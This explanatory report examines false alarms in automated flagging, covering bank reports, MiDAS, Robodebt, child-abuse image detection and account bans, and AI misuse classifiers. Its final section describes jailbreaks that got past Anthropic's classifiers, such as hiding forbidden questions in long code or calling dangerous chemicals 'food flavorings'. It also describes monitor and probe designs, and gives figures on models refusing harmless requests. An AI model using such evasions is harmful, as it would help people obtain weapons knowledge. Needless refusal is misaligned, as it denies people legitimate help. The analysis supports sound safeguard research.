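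A survey by the Bank Policy Institute (2018), which represents large American banks, tracked alarms through to law enforcement inquiries. The 19 member banks surveyed had reviewed about 16 million alarms in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alarms. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. These figures suggest roughly one inquiry for every 600 alarms. The institute wanted lighter rules, and its measure leaves out reports that investigators use without contacting the bank. GAO's survey of six federal agencies, published in 2020, found that more than 72% of their staff had used reports filed under the same law in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because investigators may search millions of reports and need only a few.

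*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) explains how penalties can make banks' reports of suspicious customers less useful. In the model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide where to look. If fines are low, the bank has little reason to watch for crime. As fines rise, the bank protects itself by reporting weaker and weaker suspicions, until its reports no longer separate suspicious customers from others. The best fine is therefore somewhere in between, and Takáts also suggested charging banks a fee for each report. He found American trends consistent with the model, but many other things changed in those years, including the laws that followed the attacks of September 2001. There is good evidence that banks report defensively, but it is much less certain how many useful leads are missed because of the extra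 reports.

Paperwork adds to the pressure, since an analyst who closes an alarm may have to justify that decision to an examiner years later. In October 2025 FinCEN and the American bank regulators told banks that they had no legal duty to document each decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This reduces the work of closing an alarm but doesn't change the penalty for missing a case.

### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–2015

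Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what people had declared when they claimed benefits with the wages their employers had reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. That suspicion became a debt for the claimant, whereas an unnecessary report about a bank customer may sit unread in a database.

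Some mismatches came from how the system calculated earnings. According to people who later sued, it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages in March and hidden them.

Michigan's MiDAS system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The claimant had ten days to respond, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. If the claimant didn't respond, the system could automatically find that they had committed fraud. A card issuer, by contrast, can hold a payment until the customer responds.

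The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times their value and 12% interest. A claimant accused of fraudulently collecting $5,000 could therefore owe $25,000 before interest. It collected by taking part of people's wages and seizing their tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

Michigan's unemployment agency made fully automatic findings of fraud from October 2013 until August 2015. In a first review of 22,427 of them, the agency reversed 20,965, or 93%. It then reviewed every fraud finding from the period, including those in which staff had played a part. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the results.

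| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Share that was wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The lower figure suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. It is still a terrible result for a system that accuses people of fraud. Staff who joined a case after MiDAS flagged it worked from the same wage records and missing replies, so their confirmation was far from independent.

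By 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million, but it continued to resist claims for harm the accusations had caused, such as bankruptcies and lost homes. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed in October to pay $20 million to settle the case. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, though roughly 44,000 cases had wrong findings.

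### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a similar arithmetic error on a larger scale. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings people had declared.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income.

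| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Averaging credits this person with A$13,000 that they did not earn while on benefits, and therefore produces a debt. The method is accurate only if someone earns the same amount all year. People who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to.

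The department had compared its records with tax data for years and sometimes averaged incomes. But its officers investigated only about 20,000 mismatches a year, and could ask employers for payroll records before deciding that anyone owed money. After the scheme expanded in 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week and no longer asked employers first. People had to find payslips, often several years old, and if they didn't reply or couldn't prove their earnings, the system used their average income. Many also paid a 10% penalty.

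This saved the department the cost of investigating, but it removed the step that made the alarms useful. A mismatch between annual and fortnightly figures is a reason to look for payslips. The department treated it as a finding of debt, although it is almost no evidence of debt when the person had irregular work, because an honest claimant would produce the same mismatch.

Later versions of the scheme gave people more time and more help from staff, but the department kept averaging. Complaints, a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman and tribunal rulings did not stop it either. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it ended the practice. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected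 A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, published its report in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, and that the proposal to Cabinet omitted this. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

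Holmes considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. She recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations for those affected, and a body with the power to audit those decisions. But her findings on the law show that staff alone would not have solved the problem, because an officer who divided annual income by 26 by hand would have produced the same unlawful debt. Officers would also have needed the time and authority to ask for payslips, which would often have shown that there was no debt.

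### Dutch officials and a risk score

Dutch officials did review cases before acting, but the results were still disastrous. From 2013 to 2019 the tax administration used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International (2021) found in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials had to look for problems without being told why a family had scored high. Under the strict rules of the time, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, so an official could correctly identify an error and still ruin a family that had committed no fraud. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection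 authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own side and contest the outcome. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a country may authorise automated decisions.

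Because the rule includes the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid it by employing someone to click "confirm". In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities advised that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and cited trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank could hardly explain a calculation it had never seen. In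 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how an automated process used their data.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, how much a score determines a decision matters more than whether a person signs it. This fits psychological research on automation bias, but it is hard to apply. A reviewer who agrees with 95% of high scores might be deferring to them, or the scores might be very accurate. To distinguish the two, a court would need to know how often the reviewer disagreed when the score was wrong, and few organisations could provide that figure.

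Article 22 would have covered the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone, unless Michigan had passed a law permitting such decisions. For the other 22,589, coverage would have depended on how strongly staff relied on the computer. It is less clear that the judgment would help in the Dutch case, where the score determined who was investigated and an official then made the finding. A right to human review would not have fixed the main fault in Robodebt, which was an unlawful formula, because a person could have applied the same formula.

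### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made only by a machine, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine, or that their involvement be meaningful.

Green argued that all of these assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this. In experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, volunteers who used a risk score to make predictions could not reliably judge how accurate the score was or how accurate they were themselves. He also argued that a law requiring oversight reassures the public even if the oversight doesn't work, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject. When the algorithm fails, the agency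 can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake instead of the officials who bought the algorithm and the company that built it.

He proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse permission.

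The Dutch affair supports Green's first argument, since officials checked the flagged families and the injustice still continued for years. Michigan's 44% supports it too, but the same table shows that wrongful accusations were about half as common in cases with human involvement as in those without. If the staff caused even part of that difference, thousands of people would have been better off with a mediocre reviewer than with none. Green could answer that they would have been even better off without MiDAS, and that a promise of review might have kept it running longer.

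*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also explain a decision, treat somebody with respect, slow a process down or take responsibility for the result. A claimant in Michigan who reached a sympathetic employee might have gained something even if that employee was poor at detecting faulty data. The paper shares Green's concern that organisations use people as scapegoats, and it recommends that lawmakers state which purpose a reviewer serves and design the job for it. These other purposes are a good answer to the claim that a reviewer who misses errors is useless, but they don't justify telling the public that errors will be caught.

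Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of Green's evidence but thinks institutions can make overseers more reliable. He suggests that overseers justify their decisions, work in groups, serve limited terms and face review by others. Courts and auditors already work this way because nobody assumes that a single judge or accountant will always be competent and honest.

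Green is right that merely requiring a person's presence can protect a bad system, and he reasonably demands evidence before an agency starts using a system. But his remedy depends on what the agency discloses. Australia's Cabinet approved the plan that became Robodebt without learning that lawyers thought it needed new legislation. A public review would have been more likely to expose the error, because anyone with irregular work could have tried the averaging formula on their own payslips.

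## Scanning online accounts for child abuse images, 2009–2026

People who lose an online account over a suspected child abuse image often can't check whether the alarm was right, because the company doesn't tell them which picture set it off. Robodebt's victims could at least have checked its formula. Independent researchers can't easily test the detectors either, since American law lets almost nobody possess such images.

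American companies have no legal duty to search their users' files, but they must report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. NCMEC received 29.3 million reports in 2021, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). Its 40 analysts would each have had to read about 2,000 a day to cover them all, so they concentrated on images that might show new victims. For many other reports, the only people who might look at the file are the company's own reviewers and a police officer.

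### Known images and new ones

The older detection method compares each upload with images that people have already judged illegal. Microsoft released PhotoDNA, the first tool to do this widely, in 2009. It turns a picture into a short code, or hash, that still matches after somebody resizes or slightly alters the picture. The company keeps a list of hashes from known abuse images and raises an alarm when an upload matches one.

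Judge Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, described how Google built its own list of hashes. Lawyers taught a team of employees the legal definition of child pornography, and when the employees judged that an image met it, they added the image's hash to the list. The industry sorts such images into four categories by the child's age and whether the image shows a sex act. As far as the court record showed, Google kept only the hashes. One person's judgment therefore applies to every later copy of an image, and a mistaken judgment makes every copy set off a false alarm.

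Matching can't find a picture that nobody has seen before. In 2018 Google developed a classifier, a model that estimates whether a new image shows abuse, and made it available to other companies. Google trained it on suspected abuse images from users' accounts and on harmless pictures, so that it would not flag photos of babies in the bath. The best argument for using a classifier is that it can lead the police to children whom nobody has identified.

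The two methods make different mistakes. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. Its hashing software, NeuralHash, was not trained to recognize abuse, so a false match could be a picture of almost anything, and a person could usually see the mistake at once. Apple also found no false matches among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of a few in a million, but it suggests that nudity does not greatly increase the rate of false matches.

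A classifier tends to wrongly flag pictures that resemble abuse, such as a medical photograph or a picture of an adult who looks young. These mistakes are harder for a reviewer to recognise, and there are probably more of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless photograph in 100,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms on a collection the size of Apple's.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses both methods on its own services. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), and the classifier for new material produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. These categories don't account for the remaining 254 reports.

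These figures don't measure how many reports were correct. Neither do the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal in the same months, because those cover every kind of violation. The classifier reports, though fewer, could still contain most of the mistakes. If one in 1,000 matching reports and one in 50 classifier reports were wrong, matching would account for about 13 mistakes and the classifier for about 40.

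### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs uploaded to iCloud for known child abuse images. The user's phone would compare each photograph with a list of known images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. A reviewer would then look at low-resolution versions of the matching pictures. If the pictures showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

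Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. To reach that figure, it assumed a photo library larger than any that existed and a false match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate in its test (three in 100 million).

The calculation from one photograph to a whole account can be reconstructed if false matches are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. Write λ for the expected number of false matches, which is the number of photographs divided by a million. When λ is small,

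P(at least 30 false matches) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^30 / 30!

For a library of one million photographs, λ is 1 and the probability is roughly one in 10^33. The library would need nearly six million photographs for the probability to reach one in a trillion.

Real photographs are not independent in this way, because people take many shots of the same scene and NeuralHash was supposed to treat slightly different versions of a picture as the same. If one shot matched by accident, the others might match too. In the worst case, requiring 30 matches would offer no more protection than requiring one. Apple's safety margin allowed for a higher error rate, which is a different problem from errors that occur together. Counting false matches per photograph also can't show how often several occur in one account.

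Somebody might also deliberately alter harmless pictures to match the list. Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on its servers to reject such pictures before a human reviewer saw them, according to a passage that Educated Guesswork quotes. Checking any that got through would have been a good use of human review, because a person can easily see that an altered picture of a dog is not abuse.

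The threshold also had a cost. Someone with 20 known abuse images would never have reached a reviewer.

Most of the opposition concerned what else the system might search for. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* called the plan a framework for potential mass surveillance, and the institute behind it joined more than 90 other groups in asking Apple to abandon the plan. Some Apple employees also objected, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Apple answered that it would use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied separately. This rule would make it hard for one government to add a political picture to the list, but it offers less protection against governments that cooperate or a law that orders Apple to change it. Estimates of false matches could not settle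 that dispute. Apple delayed the plan, then dropped it in December 2022.

### A father's photographs of his son

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the Times called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. His wife called a nurse, who told them to send photographs for the doctor to review before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. The classifier flagged them there, and two days later Google disabled his account.

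Mark had once helped to build a system for removing videos, and he expected a human reviewer to correct the mistake. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. He had lost his email, his family photographs and his phone number, which also locked him out of other accounts.

| | What they could see | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
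| Google's classifier | The photographs | Possible child abuse |
| Google's reviewers | The photographs, a video from six months earlier and, after he appealed, Mark's explanation | A severe violation of Google's policies |
| San Francisco police | Everything in the Google account, including messages, searches and location history | No crime |

The reviewers considered a medical explanation. Google had consulted paediatricians about conditions that might appear in photographs, and its head of child safety, Claire Lilley, told the Times that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. But they were looking for the explanation in the picture, which didn't show the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. The video the reviewers found when they searched the account showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember it and no longer had a copy, but thought he might have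 filmed his wife and son one morning.

The police investigator obtained a warrant for the whole account and decided that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation by post in December. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator told him to speak to Google himself. Mark appealed again with the police report enclosed, and Google refused again.

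Google stood by its decision. It was applying its own policies, so a finding that no crime had occurred did not oblige it to restore the account. It also still considered the video a problem. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested that Google also finds it easier to refuse service than to decide which family photographs are appropriate. Restoring an abuser's account could do terrible harm and embarrass the company, whereas nearly all the harm from a mistaken closure fell on Mark. He considered suing but decided it probably wasn't worth the $7,000 it would cost.

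A reviewer who sees only the flagged picture can correct the machine if it misidentified what the picture shows. Mark's photographs were close-ups of a child's genitals, and the reporter who saw them thought flagging them was understandable. They were innocent because of why he took them, which a reviewer couldn't tell from the pictures alone. Security analysts have the same difficulty when an administrator's script looks like an attack, and looking at the same evidence again doesn't resolve it.

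A reviewer could read more of the account, as the police did, but then a private company's employees would be reading a family's messages to judge whether a picture was innocent. An appeal is less intrusive because the user chooses what to disclose. In Houston, the police investigated another father over pictures a paediatrician had requested, and quickly cleared him when he showed them his messages to the doctor. Google could have asked both men for the same evidence. A doctor's records are much harder for an abuser to fake than a claim that a child was ill.

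The Houston father didn't get his account back either. Two cases can't show how often Google makes this mistake. It disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and most people in Mark's position would probably avoid publicity. The official figures don't identify the mistakes. NCMEC said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year, and both men's sons were among them.

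### Who opened the file first

The dispute in Luke Wilson's case arose because nobody at Google had opened his email attachments before the company reported them. In June 2015 Google's software matched four of them to known abuse images and reported them automatically. Nobody at NCMEC opened them either. A police officer in San Diego did, without a warrant, and used detailed descriptions of them to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Police found thousands of abuse images in the searches, and a court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

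The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. The police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. The government argued that the officer had only confirmed what Google knew, and that Google's scan was equivalent to viewing the pictures in full colour.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in September 2021 and overturned the conviction. Berzon gave two main reasons. First, the officer learned what the pictures showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. Second, he intruded further on Wilson's privacy by opening files that no person had opened before. A Google employee had once viewed what may have been identical pictures, but those belonged to someone else, and Wilson still had a right to privacy in his own copies.

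The court didn't find the matching inaccurate, and the police later found the same four pictures on Wilson's thumb drive. Berzon reasoned that the police needed a warrant because no person had viewed Wilson's files before they did. She noted that the government had barely explained how Google's hashing worked, but she treated its reliability as relevant to whether the police could get a warrant, not to whether they needed one.

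Other courts have split on the question. A California appeals court had approved the same search of Wilson's files in 2020. The federal Fifth and Sixth Circuits also allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant. The Sixth relied on a finding, which the defendant had not challenged, that hashing was highly reliable. The Second Circuit agreed with Berzon in *United States v. Maher* in 2024, and added that a match may well be enough to obtain a warrant.

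Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, an officer needs a warrant to open a reported file unless a company employee opened it before reporting it. Employee review can catch a false match, but it can also remove the need for a judge to examine the evidence.

### Meta's bans in 2025

In the spring and summer of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta, which owns both platforms, had banned them by mistake, often accusing them of child sexual exploitation. This accusation is especially serious because Meta can permanently close an account after a single such violation.

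In June, Meta confirmed to Social Media Today that a technical fault had affected some Facebook Groups and said it had fixed the problem. It denied any wider problem with Facebook or Instagram accounts.

Meta also admitted mistakes in individual cases. *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations*, by Arise News, describes a man in Aberdeen who lost his accounts on 4 June and then lost his appeal. Journalists raised his case with Meta on 3 July, and within hours it restored the accounts and apologised. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes "Ryan", a former teacher whom Instagram banned in May. The BBC understood that a human moderator checked his case in June and confirmed the violation. In late July Instagram apologised and restored the account, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case. Instagram restored another user's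 account without explaining why.

The number of mistakes is unknown. By August 2025, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC and more than 36,000 had signed a petition. It had nearly 56,000 signatures by the end of January 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *More than devastating*, but a signature doesn't prove a wrongful ban. The Massachusetts attorney general's database listed more than 300 complaints about Meta in 2025, not all of them about bans. Some people who deny breaking the rules will have broken them, and some whom Meta wrongly banned will have told nobody.

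The cases reporters raised are not a fair sample either, because reporters choose people whose stories seem credible. But they do show that Meta could find and correct mistakes that its ordinary appeals had missed. Users also said that AI handled their appeals, a claim Meta declined to discuss with the BBC. The complaints continued into the next summer, when *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal only through more AI.

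False alarms also take up investigators' time. At a trial in New Mexico, an abuse investigator testified that Meta's AI was overwhelming investigators with false reports, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. The investigator was one witness in a case against Meta, and the testimony doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. But a real report may wait behind many false ones, a danger that Google's and Meta's users seldom see.

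The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, examined a permanent account ban for the first time in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It upheld the ban, which concerned threats against a journalist. More than 750 people sent comments, many of them about child exploitation bans that the commenters considered mistaken, and some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal, but it concluded that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reexamines the same inputs. It wanted users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

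### The right to complain in Europe

Unlike the Board's principles, the European Union's Digital Services Act binds Meta. Its Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify it. It must also give reasons and tell the user about other remedies, including settlement by an outside body.

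The article's sixth paragraph requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers only complaints, so software can still impose the original ban by itself. Software can also help decide the complaint, and the article doesn't say how much a person must do. The word "solely" therefore raises the same problem of token review as in Article 22 of the GDPR.

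Requiring platforms to consider what a complaint contains may matter more than having a person involved. A moderator who must consider new evidence, such as a doctor's letter, can correct a mistake that the picture alone doesn't reveal. But the rule might not have helped a European in Mark's position, because it covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, which generally excludes private photo storage.

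Americans have no comparable right. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from most lawsuits over removing users' posts. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* (2026) notes that dozens of earlier cases over closed accounts and removed posts had also failed. In one of the two new cases, the court observed that the banned users could not identify any promise by Meta to let them appeal.

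## AI misuse classifiers and account bans, 2023–2026

Companies that run AI models can respond to an alarm by withholding a single answer instead of closing the user's account. If a question about a virus sets off an alarm in ChatGPT, for example, the user may lose only the reply. Google, by contrast, closed a father's whole account over a few pictures of his son.

Under the cost rule, a company can block an answer at a much lower probability of misuse than it needs for a ban, because a wrongly blocked answer only delays a student or scientist. To block an answer, the company has to decide whether the content is dangerous, but before banning someone for misuse, it should also consider what that person was trying to do, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question.

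### From a question to a blocked answer

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the whole sequence from a user's message to a ban. A system card is a company's published account of a model's risks and tests. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse websites and run programs for its user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could.

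The company trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons and to keep its answers on other sensitive biology general. It didn't rely on training alone, because people find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Further layers surround the model:

1. A topic classifier, which is small and fast, checks whether the content concerns biology.
2. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor works out which category of a list of biological threats the content belongs to, if any.
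3. If the category is a restricted one, the system blocks the answer.
4. Automated systems also scan conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat, and flag the account.
5. Human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help to decide whether to ban the user. In extreme cases OpenAI may tell the police.
6. A banned user can appeal.

The first three steps run while the user waits and cover all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools, but the remaining steps can take longer.

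The list of threats has three main categories. Weaponization covers help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. High-risk "dual use" covers practical help with growing or modifying a dangerous organism, which could serve a vaccine project or an attack. The low-risk category covers general scientific explanations, which the system allows. When the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's question as high-risk dual use, it has classified the content correctly but blocked a harmless user.

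OpenAI published test results for both automated checks.

| Check | What it has to tell apart | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | Samples resembling real traffic, with machine-made labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Restricted biology from other biology | Hard examples that biology experts labelled | 83.8% | 64.7% |

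The topic classifier's precision is the share of flagged content that is about biology, whether or not it is dangerous. A pupil's homework on cell division therefore counts as a true alarm. About a quarter of the flagged content is not about biology, but these mistakes lead only to a second check, so OpenAI could set the threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of biological content.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and on cases on the borderline between high-risk and low-risk biology. The company acknowledged that it had favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses, so the monitor's mistakes affect users directly.

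The two recalls were measured on different test material, so their product, about 80%, isn't a valid estimate of how much restricted content the checks catch together. OpenAI's advisers thought an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, which would give the monitor many chances to catch them even if it missed one answer. Those chances aren't independent, though, because someone who finds a jailbreak that works can use it again.

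### Test precision and real traffic

Real traffic would have to contain restricted and harmless requests in the same proportions as the test, and of equal difficulty, for the monitor's 64.7% to mean that about two thirds of blocked answers deserve to be blocked.

OpenAI's results don't give the proportion of test examples that were restricted. If half were, the monitor's recall of 83.8% and precision of 64.7% would mean that it flagged about 46% of the harmless examples. If 100 of 100,000 real conversations about biology were restricted, the monitor would catch about 84 of them at the same recall, and its precision would depend on how often it flagged ordinary questions.

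| Assumed false-positive rate on real traffic | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, as on the test set | 84 | about 45,700 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 100 | 46% |

The first row is surely too pessimistic, because most biology questions are much easier to classify than examples chosen for their difficulty. But even a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 leaves precision below the test figure. The test is useful for comparing successive versions of the monitor, but even a better score on the same examples wouldn't show how many of the people the monitor stops are harmless.

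### Classifiers measured on real traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports a figure from real use. The name comes from the written set of rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to produce training examples.

An earlier version checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question through long code, or by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. The newer classifiers check the answer together with the question. Google's reviewers lacked that kind of context when they judged Mark's photographs.

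The new system also begins with a cheap check. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A "linear probe" takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability:

probability of harm at token t = σ(w · a_t + c)

Here a_t is the list of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant c, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe requires almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

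A single alarm stops the rest of an answer, so a long answer gives a probe thousands of chances to stop it by mistake. The researchers reduced false alarms by averaging the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd word is no longer enough to trigger an alarm. When the averaged score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the probe's score and the classifier's score with nearly equal weights.

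This combination works partly because the two checks make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to an external classifier also improved detection more than adding a second external classifier did. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

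Anthropic tried the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole refused 0.05% of all queries. At those rates, ten million queries would lead to about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

The 0.05% sets a limit on false alarms, because the system can't have wrongly refused more queries than it refused altogether. It doesn't give precision, which is

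precision = (b × r) / share of queries refused

If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the system catches every one, then 100 of the 5,000 refusals are correct, or 2%. If one in 10,000 is real, 20% of the refusals are correct. Somebody would have to read a sample of the refused queries to find out which percentage is closer to the truth.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first published version. Most of that improvement seems to have come before the new design. When they rebuilt the older design with updated models, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, and one of their intermediate designs refused 0.036%. The clearer gain is in efficiency, since the final system needs about 3.5% of the computing power of the rebuilt older one.

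The researchers also paid people to attack it. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, these "red-teamers" found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the difference could be chance. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, but if attempts were independent, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time.

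OpenAI has adopted a similar probe. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's most capable public model, describes a topic classifier and reasoning monitor that cover computer attacks as well as biology and chemistry. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations. If the system detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, it pauses the text on the user's screen during a separate check, then either blocks the answer or continues. A false alarm at that stage briefly delays the answer.

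Stricter safeguards can make each refusal weaker evidence of misuse. SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests it had sorted in advance.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that should be refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless requests | 1% | 4.7% |
| Factor by which a refusal multiplies the odds of misuse | 66 | 18 |

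The last row is the ratio of the first two. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, then per million requests Astra would stop 167 more dangerous ones than its predecessor and about 37,000 more harmless ones, or about 220 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. That could easily be worthwhile for refusing requests that might help somebody spread a disease, but it would be a very bad basis for closing accounts.

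OpenAI found the same tendency in its own biology tests, where the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% and the share of the most severe requests answered unsafely fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. Those tests covered the model without the surrounding monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests on other subjects than earlier models did.

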